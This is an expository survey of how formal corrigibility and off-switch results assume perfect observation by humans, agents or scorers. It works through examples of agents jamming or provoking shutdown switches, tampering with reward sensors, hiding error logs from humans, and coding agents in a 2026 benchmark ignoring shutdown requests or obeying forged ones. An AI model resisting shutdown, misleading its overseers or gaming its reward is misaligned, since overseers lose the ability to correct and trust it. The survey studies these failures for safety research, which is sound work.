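# Perfect-observation assumptions in formal results on corrigibility and shutdown

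## States, observations and three places where perfect sight is assumed

Corrigibility is the disposition of an artificial agent to accept correction and shutdown without preventing, provoking or evading them. The shutdown problem is the narrower task of building an agent that stops when its operators ask, leaves them free to ask, and otherwise does useful work. AI safety researchers have proved theorems about when an agent will leave its off switch alone, about agents that learn as though nobody had ever interrupted them, and about agents that avoid side effects.

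Many of the proofs contain a perfect-observation assumption. They assume, explicitly or through their notation, that the human (H), the agent (A) or the function scoring the agent has the true value of some part of the state. The state is everything about the world that affects how good an outcome is, whether or not anyone sees it. An observation is what one party receives about the state, and it may be incomplete or wrong.

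### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out the problem in the form that most later work uses. Its agent maximises the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For almost any such function, the agent can reach higher values if it keeps running, so it has some reason to take any action that lowers the chance of shutdown, even without a survival instinct.

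A robot must carry a box through a closed door while H sits beside an off switch. Delivery earns 10 points, shutdown earns 0, and H will press the switch with probability 0.3. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it expects 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. If it can jam the switch by giving up 1 point, it gets 9 for certain, so it jams the switch. Raising the reward for shutdown does not fix this in general. If shutdown earns 15 points, the robot expects 11.5 from leaving the switch alone, but it can get 14 by giving up 1 point to frighten H into pressing it. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the robot has an incentive to prevent the press when the shutdown payoff is too low and to cause it when the payoff is too high.

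They ask that the agent's utility function meet at least five requirements:

1. A shuts down when H presses the button.
2. A has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. A has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the press.
4. Any subagents or successors that A builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, A pursues its ordinary task.

In 2015 they knew of no utility function that met all five. Later work has used the list to judge new proposals. The method in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), for instance, satisfies the first three items and the last, and has an extension for successors. But every item concerns what A does or has reason to do. A could meet all five while H never presses the shutdown button because H cannot see what A is doing. Carey and Everitt (2023) addressed this by adding a requirement that A keep H informed enough to ask for shutdown when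 it would help.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the claim about "almost any" goal. He argues that the usefulness of survival is not enough to make an agent resist shutdown, because the agent may have several goals, including regard for human preferences, and the outcome depends on their weights. He adds that a shutdown request should lead the agent to raise its estimate of the harm in continuing. His target is the use of the shutdown problem in arguments for existential risk, and he is right that the usefulness of survival alone does not establish how strong the incentive to resist is relative to everything else an agent might value. But his point about requests depends on what H can observe, because a request is evidence of harm only to the extent that H can foresee that harm.

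### A robot, a switch and a vase

The standard model of an agent choosing actions over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. "Markov" here means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. The best policy maximises expected utility, which here is the sum of rewards averaged over possible outcomes, usually with later rewards discounted.

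Now suppose that a vase stands right behind the robot's door with probability 0.3. A delivery that leaves the vase whole earns 10, a delivery that smashes it earns −20, and stopping earns 0. In an MDP the policy takes the state itself as input, so the robot knows whether the vase is there before it acts. The agent may be unsure what its actions will do, but Kaelbling and colleagues note that it has "complete and perfect perceptual abilities" for observing the current state. The best policy pushes the door when the way is clear and stops when it is not, for an average of 0.7 × 10 = 7 points.

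With a wooden door the model has to change. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, adds a set of observations and an observation function $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of receiving observation $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The policy now works from a belief $b$, a probability for each possible state, which summarises all that the agent has done and observed. After each step the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

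$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

If the robot taps on the door, it hears a clink with probability 0.8 when the vase is there and 0.2 when it is not. Tapping moves nothing, so the sum in the formula equals the old belief. After a clink, the probability of a vase rises from 0.3 to 0.24/0.38, about 0.63, and pushing has an expected value of roughly −8.9. After silence, the probability falls to about 0.10 and pushing has an expected value of about 7.1. The best policy is to tap and push only after silence, which averages 4.4 points. A robot that could not tap would push every time and average 1. Tapping recovers a good part of the value lost to the wooden door, but the robot still smashes the vase in six runs out of a hundred, even though its reasoning and goals are not at fault.

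A setting is partially observable when at least one party's observation does not determine the state. The shutdown problem has two parties, and often a third who trains or scores the agent. Any of them may be unable to fully observe the state.

### Human-side, agent-side, scoring-side

The human-side assumption is that H knows what the action will do. It is easiest to find in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), whose theorem states that an agent serving H's interests never loses by waiting for the decision of a rational H. In the paper, $U_a$ is the true worth of the proposed action to H, and H's policy is a function $\pi^H:\mathbb{R}\to[0,1]$ from $U_a$ to the probability that she allows the action. To follow that policy at the door, H must know whether $U_a$ is 10 or −20, so she must know about the vase. A footnote allows H and A to have different information,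 but in the case it describes, A lacks a fact that H has.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, point out that almost all earlier analysis of the shutdown problem assumes H fully observes the environment. In their model, H's policy takes her observation as its input, and the theorem no longer holds in general.

The agent-side assumption is that A reads the state, or at least the shutdown signal, correctly. In Soares and colleagues' model, A receives an observation $o$ after its first action, and the button counts as pressed if $o$ belongs to a set called Press. The notation has no separate symbol for whether H physically pressed the button. Their guarantee of shutdown, for an agent whose utility function makes it indifferent to the press, therefore covers an agent "which observes Press". If H presses the button but a loose wire stops the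 signal from reaching A, A's observation falls outside Press and the guarantee does not apply. If someone with no authority to shut A down forges the signal, A shuts down anyway.

Current language models run into both difficulties. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded sessions of coding agents and gave seven models a tool for checking the signature on a request. On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, the models failed to comply in 3.6% of cases. When requests came as plain text that the models couldn't check, Fable 5 failed to comply in 23.0% of cases, compared with 0% with the tool, and Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 47.5%, compared with 11.7%. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed slightly less often without the tool. Biyani and colleagues also planted fake requests in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the more compliant models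 on real requests, stopped for 26 of 32 fakes, while Qwen stopped for none.

The runs with the tool also included instructions naming a trusted operator, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking. Agents can also read the signal correctly and still not comply. In the tests built on recorded conversations with developers, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine. Those failures come from the agents' objectives or training rather than from faulty observation.

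The scoring-side assumption is that whoever computes A's reward knows the true state. If a theorem defines A's objective on the true state, anyone who trains A on that objective needs this knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) separates the true reward $\dot R(s)$ from the observed reward $\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$, where the corruption function $C_s$ describes how state $s$ distorts the signal. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

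Everitt and colleagues prove that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no method of learning can do well. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which the true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes to match. The two worlds produce identical observed rewards, so an agent cannot distinguish them however much data it collects, and a policy that gets a high true reward in one gets a low true reward in the other. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst policy, where regret is the shortfall in true reward against a policy that knows which world it is in. Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since the observed reward has no connection to the true one when every corruption is allowed. The result shows that a positive guarantee needs some stated link between the two, such as a set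 of states in which the designers know the signal to be sound.

The same gap appears when the score comes from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of an agent's behaviour, and a learning algorithm infers a reward function from their choices. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) write $J$ for a policy's expected true return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its expected return as judged by H from her observations and beliefs. They show that when each state always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited data selects policies that maximise $J_{\text{obs}}$.

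In the door example, suppose that the robot can now see the vase but H scores it from a silent camera on the near side. She cannot tell a clean delivery from one that breaks the vase, so she gives every delivery the average score, 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point. By her scores, a robot that pushes every time earns 1 point per run, and a careful robot that stops for the vase earns 0.7, because three runs in ten end without a delivery. In fact, the careless robot earns 1 point per run and the careful robot earns 7. Training on her scores would favour the careless robot, although H is honest and her beliefs about the vase are reasonable.

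### What each symbol is a function of

A perfect-observation assumption is usually implicit in the type of some function rather than listed among a theorem's conditions. A reader can find it by checking what each symbol in the theorem is a function of and who must evaluate it. If that party does not have the input, the theorem assumes perfect observation.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives A five separate objectives, which take different inputs. The objective for deference, which means waiting for the human's decision, depends only on A's move. The objective for preserving access to the off switch uses A's belief. The objective for truthfulness compares A's messages with the true state.

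| Symbol | Function of | Who must evaluate it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| H's policy in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | True worth of the action | H | Human-side |
| H's policy in Garber and colleagues | H's own observation | H | None |
| A's final action in Soares and colleagues | A's first action and its observation, which stands in for the press | A | Agent-side |
| $J$ in Lang and colleagues | True sequence of states | Whoever trains A | Scoring-side |
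| Truthfulness in Nayebi | A's messages and observation, and the true state | Whoever scores A | Scoring-side |
| Switch access in Nayebi | A's belief before and after its move | A | Agent-side, if the belief has to be accurate |
| Deference in Nayebi | A's own move | Whoever scores A | None |

A function of the true state is harmless if it only defines what counts as best. Garber and colleagues let the payoff depend on a state that neither H nor A fully sees, and their optimal policies still make sense because the payoff can be averaged over the possible states. The scoring-side assumption comes in when somebody has to produce an agent that maximises that payoff.

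Replacing the state with a belief does not always remove the assumption either. Kaelbling and colleagues score an action in a POMDP by its reward averaged over the agent's belief, and they concede that the agent seems to earn reward for merely believing that things are good. They answer that the belief comes from a correct model of the world and of the sensors. If a robot's model of clinks is faulty, it can score well on this measure even when the room is full of broken china.

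### Ignorance, error and deception

H can fail to press the switch through ignorance, error or deception, and a guarantee may hold for one of these but not another. Ignorance means that H has a poor observation, error means that H chooses poorly despite a good observation, and deception means that the agent has shaped what H observes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for error. Their "noisily rational" H lets an action go ahead with probability

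$$\pi^H(U_a;\beta) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-U_a/\beta)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how erratic she is: near zero she always chooses correctly, and as it grows her choice approaches a coin toss. The input is still $U_a$. This H makes mistakes about a quantity that she can see, so adding noise to her choices leaves the human-side assumption where it was.

With $\beta = 10$, a noisy H who knows that the vase is behind the door lets the robot through about 12% of the time. An H who makes no errors but cannot see past the door calculates that pushing is worth 1 point on average, so she lets the robot through every time, whether or not the vase is there. The noisy H also makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. If the true loss were 200 points, the formula would put her chance of a mistake at about two in a billion. Higher stakes may make the ignorant H more cautious in both states, but they do not help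 her tell the states apart.

A model can represent deception only if A's behaviour affects what H observes. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) make H's observation depend on A's action as well as on the state, but they write of "interference" and avoid the word "deception". If H knows A's policy, she can allow for it, and her beliefs stay calibrated. For example, an H who knows that the robot always hangs a sheet over the camera learns less from the picture but isn't misled. A false belief requires a further assumption, such as that H takes her observations at face value without considering how A may have influenced them.

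Lang and colleagues define deception, following an earlier philosophical definition, as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some end other than the truth. In their model H's observation depends on the state alone. The model leaves out agents that report on their own results, such as an asset manager that assures its client of gains while the investments lose money. But A can still mislead H by steering towards states that look better than they are. In one of their examples a software assistant redirects the error messages from a failed installation so that they never reach the log, and H, finding no errors, may rate the work too highly. So when the observation function omits A's action, the symbol test must also include a check of whether A can influence the state on which H's observation depends.

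## The off-switch game: a human who knows what the action is worth

In the off-switch game, A has an action ready but does not know whether it would be good for H. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write $U_a$ for the action's worth to H and give A three moves. A can act at once, bypassing H or disabling the switch. It can tell H what it proposes and wait for her to allow the action or press the off switch. Or it can switch itself off. H and A receive the same payoff, which is 0 for shutdown.

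| A's move | Payoff if H would press | Payoff if H would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | $U_a$ |
| Act | $U_a$ | $U_a$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the action is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3, and A knows only these odds. If A acts, it gets 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0 on average, and if it switches itself off, it gets 0. If A waits and H knows the action's value, she allows it when it is worth +4 and stops it when it is worth −6, so A gets 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average. A does better by waiting because H's decision depends on something A does not know.

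### Theorem 1 and its proof

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure A's incentive to defer by $\Delta$, the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[U_a\,\pi^H(U_a)] - \max\{0,\ \mathbb{E}[U_a]\}$$

As before, $\pi^H(U_a)$ is the probability that H allows the action. In the lottery above, $\Delta$ is 2.8 − 1.0 = 1.8. Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the smaller of two differences, so the formula can also be written as

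$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[-U_a(1-\pi^H(U_a))],\ \mathbb{E}[U_a\,\pi^H(U_a)]\}$$

The left-hand term is what A gains by waiting instead of acting, which is the harm H prevents minus any benefit she blocks. The right-hand term is what A gains by waiting instead of switching itself off.

Theorem 1 concerns a rational H, who allows the action when $U_a \geq 0$ and presses the switch otherwise. For this H, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is strictly positive if A thinks the action could be either good or bad. To prove this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues substitute H's policy into the second formula. The left-hand term becomes the average harm avoided, which in the lottery is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. The right-hand term becomes the average benefit kept, which is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Neither term can be negative, and both are positive whenever good and bad outcomes are both possible.

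The result holds even when A is almost sure that the action is good. If the chance of the −6 outcome fell to 0.01, waiting would still be worth 0.06 more than acting. But the result requires H's decision to track the action's worth. If lightning triggered the switch half the time instead, waiting would be worth only 0.5 in the original lottery, and A would do better to act.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to an older one on the value of information, under which free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that the older theorem requires the agent to maximise expected utility and be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases can rationally refuse free information, and exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general.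 These objections concern how A reasons, so they would apply even if H knew everything.

### The line that needs an informed human

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduce the perfect-observation assumption into the proof when they substitute H's policy. The policy switches from 0 to 1 exactly where $U_a$ crosses zero, so H must always know the sign of $U_a$, though not its size. Rationality alone cannot give her the sign, since a rational person who doesn't know it has to decide using the expected value of $U_a$.

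$U_a$ depends on facts about the world, such as whether a vase stands behind the door, as well as on H's preferences. The assumption that H knows $U_a$ looks mild because the paper treats $U_a$ as H's "type", the game-theoretic term for a player's private characteristic, and people usually know their own preferences better than a machine does. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) even states that the human knows her utility function "by definition".

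A's incentive to leave the switch alone can shrink or disappear if H has only imperfect evidence. Suppose she reads a gauge that shows the sign of $U_a$ correctly nine times in ten, while A still knows only the odds. She allows the action when the gauge reads positive, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 2.8 − 0.1 × 1.8 = 2.34, and $\Delta$ falls from 1.8 to 1.34. With a gauge that is right 70% of the time, $\Delta$ is 0.42. Below about 61%, the action has a positive expected value even after a negative reading, so a rational H allows it every time. Waiting is then worth as much as acting, and A has no reason either to disable the switch or to leave it alone.

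In this example $\Delta$ is never negative, but A has no strict incentive to defer once H's evidence is too weak to change her decision. A also has no private information here. Garber and colleagues show that if A knows something H does not, acting without her can be strictly better.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues only briefly discuss differences between what H and A know. Besides the footnote about a fact that H has and A lacks, they remark that H can typically observe A and so make a "somewhat informed choice" about the switch. They leave uncertainty in H's information about A's plans for future work. The formal game doesn't include observations by H or any way for A to affect them.

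### Humans who choose badly

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do relax the assumption that H is rational. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. They model human error with the softmax policy from the previous section, in which H's chance of a mistake grows with the error parameter $\beta$ and shrinks as more is at stake. In the +4/−6 lottery, waiting remains the robot's best move until $\beta$ reaches about 10.8, when H wrongly blocks 41% of good actions and wrongly allows 36% of bad ones.

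The softmax policy is an odd model of a toddler, though. It makes the child most reliable when the car is about to crash, but a real toddler might not notice the danger.

For an agent whose belief about $U_a$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU_a}\right] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

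where $C$ is the event that H overrules A's best guess. The subtracted term is what A would lose if H overruled it at random. The other term is A's uncertainty multiplied by the average rate at which H's approval rises with the action's worth. If H approves better actions no more often than worse ones, A gains nothing by asking her.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, turn this into an exact threshold for a softmax H. A defers if and only if

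$$|\mu| \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

with indifference when the two sides are equal. For positive $\mu$, the proof starts from the difference between waiting and acting:

$$\Delta = -\int \frac{x}{e^{x/\beta}+1}\,\varphi_{\mu,\sigma}(x)\,dx$$

where $\varphi_{\mu,\sigma}$ is the normal density. Agrawal and colleagues take a factor of $e^{-x/2\beta}$ out of the fraction. Multiplying the density by this factor lowers its mean by $\sigma^2/2\beta$, apart from a positive constant. What remains of the fraction is an odd function, positive for positive $x$ and equally negative for negative $x$. The integral therefore has the same sign as the shifted mean, $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$, and $\Delta$ has the opposite sign. A symmetry argument covers negative $\mu$, where the alternative to waiting is for A to switch itself off.

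The +4/−6 lottery has a mean of 1 and a variance of 21. With a normal belief of the same mean and variance, A would stop deferring at $\beta$ = 10.5, close to the 10.8 for the lottery. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the threshold grows without limit and A always defers, as in Theorem 1. The threshold has no term for the quality of H's observation, because H still responds to the true $U_a$.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether designers could secure deference by making A very uncertain, using a simulated designer who programs A for unknown customers. Inflating A's variance strengthened its incentive to wait, but A produced the most value for customers when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess uncertainty reduced that value more when A had more actions to choose from.

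Wängberg and colleagues drop both the normal belief and the softmax formula. Their H makes the better choice with some probability and the worse one otherwise, and the probabilities may differ for good and bad actions. A then needs five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average worth if good and if bad, and H's reliability in each case. Write $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the probabilities that the action is good or bad, $e^+$ and $e^-$ for the average worths, and $r^+$ and $r^-$ for H's reliability. The value of waiting is

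$$p^+ r^+ e^+ + p^-(1-r^-)\,e^-$$

The printed theorem has $r^-$ in place of $1-r^-$, but the proof uses the correct term. The formula also requires that H's reliability not depend on how good a good action is or how bad a bad one is. A softmax H does not meet this condition in general, but she does in the lottery, which has only one good outcome and one bad one.

Wängberg and colleagues describe a game in which H observes $U_a$ and A does not. But their reliability numbers could equally describe an H who chooses perfectly on poor evidence. The H with the 90% gauge behaves exactly like an H who sees $U_a$ and makes the wrong choice one time in ten. The two come apart when reliability is low:

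| H in the +4/−6 lottery | Value of waiting | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Informed and rational | 2.80 | 1.80 |
| Rational, with a 90% gauge | 2.34 | 1.34 |
| Informed, wrong 10% of the time | 2.34 | 1.34 |
| Rational, with a 60% gauge | 1.00 | 0 |
| Informed, wrong 40% of the time | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| Informed, softmax with $\beta$ = 10 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| Informed, softmax with $\beta$ = 20 | 0.77 | −0.23 |

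A rational H with a poor gauge of the action's worth knows that the gauge is poor and stops relying on it. An erratic H cannot correct for her own errors this way, so A does slightly better by acting without her.

### Errors on the agent's side

Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, keeps H fully informed but allows A to be wrong about what H wants. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, A learns H's reward function by interacting with her. At every step, H observes the state and recommends an action, which A may or may not follow. H's reward depends on a number $\theta$, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which she knows and A does not. A risky course of action gives a reward of $2-52\theta$ and a safe one gives 1. With probability 0.9 A has the correct formula, but with probability 0.1 a programming error has changed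 the sign, and A believes the risky course gives $2+52\theta$.

If A is faulty, it calculates that the risky course will yield either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes that course whatever H recommends. When $\theta$ is 1, the risky course actually loses H 50 points. This happens in 5% of games and lowers her average by 2.5 points, while the other 95% can add at most 1.9. H therefore loses on average whatever she does, and a shutdown button does not help if A decides whether to obey it.

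If the designers hard-code A to obey the button, H can recommend the safe course and then press the button if A takes the risky one. This gives her an average of 0.9. But if A can choose a route on which the button doesn't work, a faulty A takes that route, because H might otherwise press the button.

Theorem 1 does not cover these cases because it requires A to have correct beliefs about H's reward. With the same error in the +4/−6 lottery, A would count the −6 as +6. A would then see no possible harm, so $\Delta$ would be zero with a perfectly rational H, and any chance of a mistaken press would make it negative. H could foresee the loss but be unable to prevent it. Carey argues for shutdown systems that depend on fewer things being correct, such as one small, verified module that works even when the reward function is wrong.

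A also has to receive H's answer correctly. Neth considers an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. The assistant thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5. Neth then supposes that a noisy channel sometimes turns a "yes" into a "no" or the reverse. If the channel flips more than about 1.2% of answers, asking first is worth less than 40 and the assistant should book at once. In the +4/−6 lottery, the channel would have to flip more than 39% of answers before acting became better. The hotel assistant is already fairly confident and has little to gain by asking, so a small error rate cancels the benefit.

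### Costly questions and other sources of information

The game also assumes that asking H takes none of her time or attention. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results depend on this. If a question takes $c$ points' worth of H's time or attention, A should ask in the +4/−6 lottery only if $c$ is at most 1.8, and in the hotel example only if it is at most 0.5. An assistant that makes hundreds of small decisions a day would therefore act on most of them without asking, and its user might well prefer that. But A's beliefs determine which decisions reach H, so if A is confidently wrong about an action, it sees little value in asking and H never gets to use what she knows. Later work on signalling games treats the burden of communication in more detail.

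Freedman and Gleave also relaxed the assumption that the game lasts a single round. Suppose today's action is worth −6 and A could do something tomorrow worth +5. If H presses the switch to stop today's action, A loses the 5 points by shutting down. It would do better to treat the press as a rejection of today's action and keep running. Giving H a third answer, "not this, but carry on", removes the conflict, because she can then reserve shutdown for cases where nothing A might do later is worthwhile. But to use the three answers correctly, H has to know the worth of both today's action and A's future options.

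Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of their game, which is that A learns about the objective only from H's decision. With other sources of information, A might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide. *The Veto Variable*, a 2026 paper on human override, describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture" for this reason.

In the one-shot game, this concern applies only if H is imperfect or asking her lowers the payoff. An informed and rational H already secures the best outcome in every state, worth 2.8 in the lottery, so no other source of information can improve on that. With a softmax H at $\beta$ = 2, waiting is worth 2.38. If A could find the sign of $U_a$ with 95% accuracy, it would expect 2.57 from investigating and deciding alone. Assuming that H is perfectly informed therefore also keeps the theorem from failing when A has other sources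 of information.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an agent uncertain about its goal may do best to learn the goal by observing people, and that once it has learned all it can, it no longer has a reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a formal counterpart: if A is certain of $U_a$, waiting is optimal only if H is rational. In the lottery, an A that was certain of the +4 outcome would lose about 0.48 points by waiting for the softmax H with $\beta$ = 2, who would wrongly press the switch 12% of the time. Ignoring H does no harm if A's certainty is justified, but an A that has learned the wrong goal also ignores H, just as Carey's faulty agent does.

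### Several agents, one informed human

Recent versions of the game add more agents and still assume that H knows what their actions are worth. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies two agents that can each act or ask for supervision. The agents are unsure which of several games they are playing, but H "knows which game is being played in each instance". For some beliefs, an agent becomes more inclined to ask for supervision as H becomes less rational, which does not happen in the single-agent game.

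Agrawal and colleagues ask whether agents that defer when alone also defer together. In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager, H, can stop either one. Each agent believes its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48, each with a variance of 1. H's error parameter is 1, so the threshold for deferring is 0.5. Either agent would defer if the other campaign were off. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and their joint worth is 0.4 times the first's worth plus 0.6 times the second's.

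With two agents, the only stable outcome without randomised moves is that both launch without asking. If the second agent launches, the first agent's launch changes the total by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' worths. By the first agent's own beliefs, this contribution has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The threshold is therefore only 0.16, so the agent launches. In effect, it launches to stop H from running only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money. If the joint worth were the sum of the two campaigns' worths, each agent's contribution would not depend on the other, and agents that defer alone would also defer together.

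The manager in this example "observes the true utilities" and errs only in choosing between them. If she made no errors, waiting would be at least as good as any other move for each agent, however the campaigns affected one another, because she would always pick the best combination still open to her. To do that, she must know what each campaign would earn alone and what they would earn together. With ten waiting agents, she would have 1,024 combinations to compare, and knowing the worth of each action separately would not be enough unless the effects add up.

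## When the agent knows something the human does not

In the earlier lottery, the action is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. If H's gauge shows the sign of $U_a$ correctly 80% of the time and A knows only the odds, waiting for H is worth 1.88, while acting at once is worth 1.0. H's poor information alone therefore does not give A a reason to stop deferring.

Now suppose A learns the true value of $U_a$ before it moves, while H still has only her gauge. A can then get 2.8 by acting when the action is good and switching itself off when the action is bad. If A always waits and H follows her gauge, A still gets 1.88. H is as rational and well informed as before, and she and A still share a payoff, but A now loses 0.92 by leaving every decision to her.

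Unlike errors from the gauge, softmax errors become rarer as the stakes rise. With $\beta$ = 4, a softmax H allows 18% of the −6 actions, about as many as the H with the gauge. But if both payoffs are ten times larger, an A that knows $U_a$ loses only about 0.001 points by waiting for the softmax H, compared with 9.2 points for the H with the gauge.

### The partially observable off-switch game

Garber and colleagues built a version of the off-switch game in which each party may know something that the other does not. It has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a prior probability for each state, and a function $\mathbb{O}$ that gives the joint probability of H's and A's observations in each state. The game runs as follows:

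1. Nature draws a state $S$. H receives an observation $O^H$ and A receives an observation $O^A$.
2. A acts, waits for H, or switches itself off.
3. If A waits, H allows the action or presses the switch.
4. Both receive $u_a(S)$ if the action goes ahead and $u_o(S)$ if it does not.

A's policy takes only $O^A$ as input, and H's takes only $O^H$. Garber and colleagues point out that the problem could not appear in the original game, because only A was missing information.

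The results concern optimal policy pairs, the rules for H and A that together give the highest expected common payoff. At least one optimal pair never randomises, so in a small game one can find it by listing all the pairs that never randomise and comparing their payoffs.

### The File Deletion Game

Garber and colleagues illustrate the model with an assistant, A, that helps a human, H, delete some files. H's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only H knows which. A's code is equally likely to be legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only A knows which. Modern code crashes a 1.0 system, while legacy code on 2.0 merely fails to delete the files. Not running the code is worth 0.

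| H's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If A always waits, H learns nothing about the code from its request. On version 1.0 the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she allows it. The pair earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average.

A has nine possible policies, since it can make any of three moves for each of the two kinds of code. The table gives the expected payoff of each policy when H responds as well as she can.

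| | Waits with modern code | Runs modern code | Switches off with modern code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits with legacy code | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Runs legacy code | **7/4** | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Switches off with legacy code | 5/4 | 0 | 0 |

The best policy is to run legacy code without asking and to wait for H's decision on modern code. H still refuses on version 1.0 and allows on 2.0, so the pair earns (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 on average. The improvement over always waiting comes entirely from legacy code on version 1.0, which is worth +3 but which H would have refused for fear of a crash. Running legacy code on 2.0 loses a point, but H would have allowed that too. If H could see both the version and the code, the pair would earn 2.

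Garber and colleagues describe waiting as an implicit message. If H knows A's policy, she can infer from a request that the code is modern, so she knows exactly what running it would do. She can infer this only because A doesn't always ask.

The same effect can make H's decision add nothing, even when A never bypasses the off switch. In the lottery, an A that knows $U_a$ could wait when the action is good and switch itself off when it is bad. H's best response is then to ignore her gauge and allow every request, which gives the full payoff of 2.8. If H does not know A's policy and keeps following the gauge, she blocks a fifth of the good actions and the payoff falls to 2.24.

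### Who needs to know what

Theorem 1 of the original game required H to know the sign of $U_a$. Garber and colleagues replace this with a comparison between H and A. A's observations are redundant if they carry no information about the state beyond what H's observation already gives. Formally, $O^A$ is independent of $S$ given $O^H$. H's observations are redundant if the same holds with the two parties exchanged. Their Proposition 4.3 has two halves:

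- If A's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which A always waits.
- If H's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which A never waits.

To see why, imagine a judge who sees both observations. The judge does best by running the action whenever $u_a(S) - u_o(S)$ has a positive expected value given both, and no policy pair can beat this. If A's observations are redundant, then

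$$\mathbb{E}[u_a(S)-u_o(S)\mid O^H,O^A]=\mathbb{E}[u_a(S)-u_o(S)\mid O^H]$$

The right-hand side depends only on what H has seen, so H can make the judge's decision herself if A always waits. If the roles are exchanged, A can make the decision without H. Garber and colleagues prove the same result with a longer argument. They first give A a copy of H's observation, then show that the policy pair in which A always waits remains optimal when A returns to its own, noisier observation.

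The premise about observation enters this proof through the equation. It allows H to be badly informed about the world, as long as A has nothing useful to add. The proof would also hold under a slightly weaker condition, in which A's observation can change the size of the expected gain but never its sign. For example, A may know how long a job will take or which library it will use, and can still leave the decision to H if knowing this would not change her answer.

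The lottery with the 80% gauge meets the condition when A knows only the odds. When A knows $U_a$, H's reading is a noisy copy of what A already knows, so her observations are redundant and A never needs to ask. If H and A both read the same gauge, both halves of the proposition apply, and A gets 1.88 whether it asks H or follows the gauge itself. Redundancy therefore gives a weaker guarantee than Theorem 1, because A may be indifferent to waiting, whereas under Theorem 1 it had a strict incentive to wait whenever the action could be good or bad.

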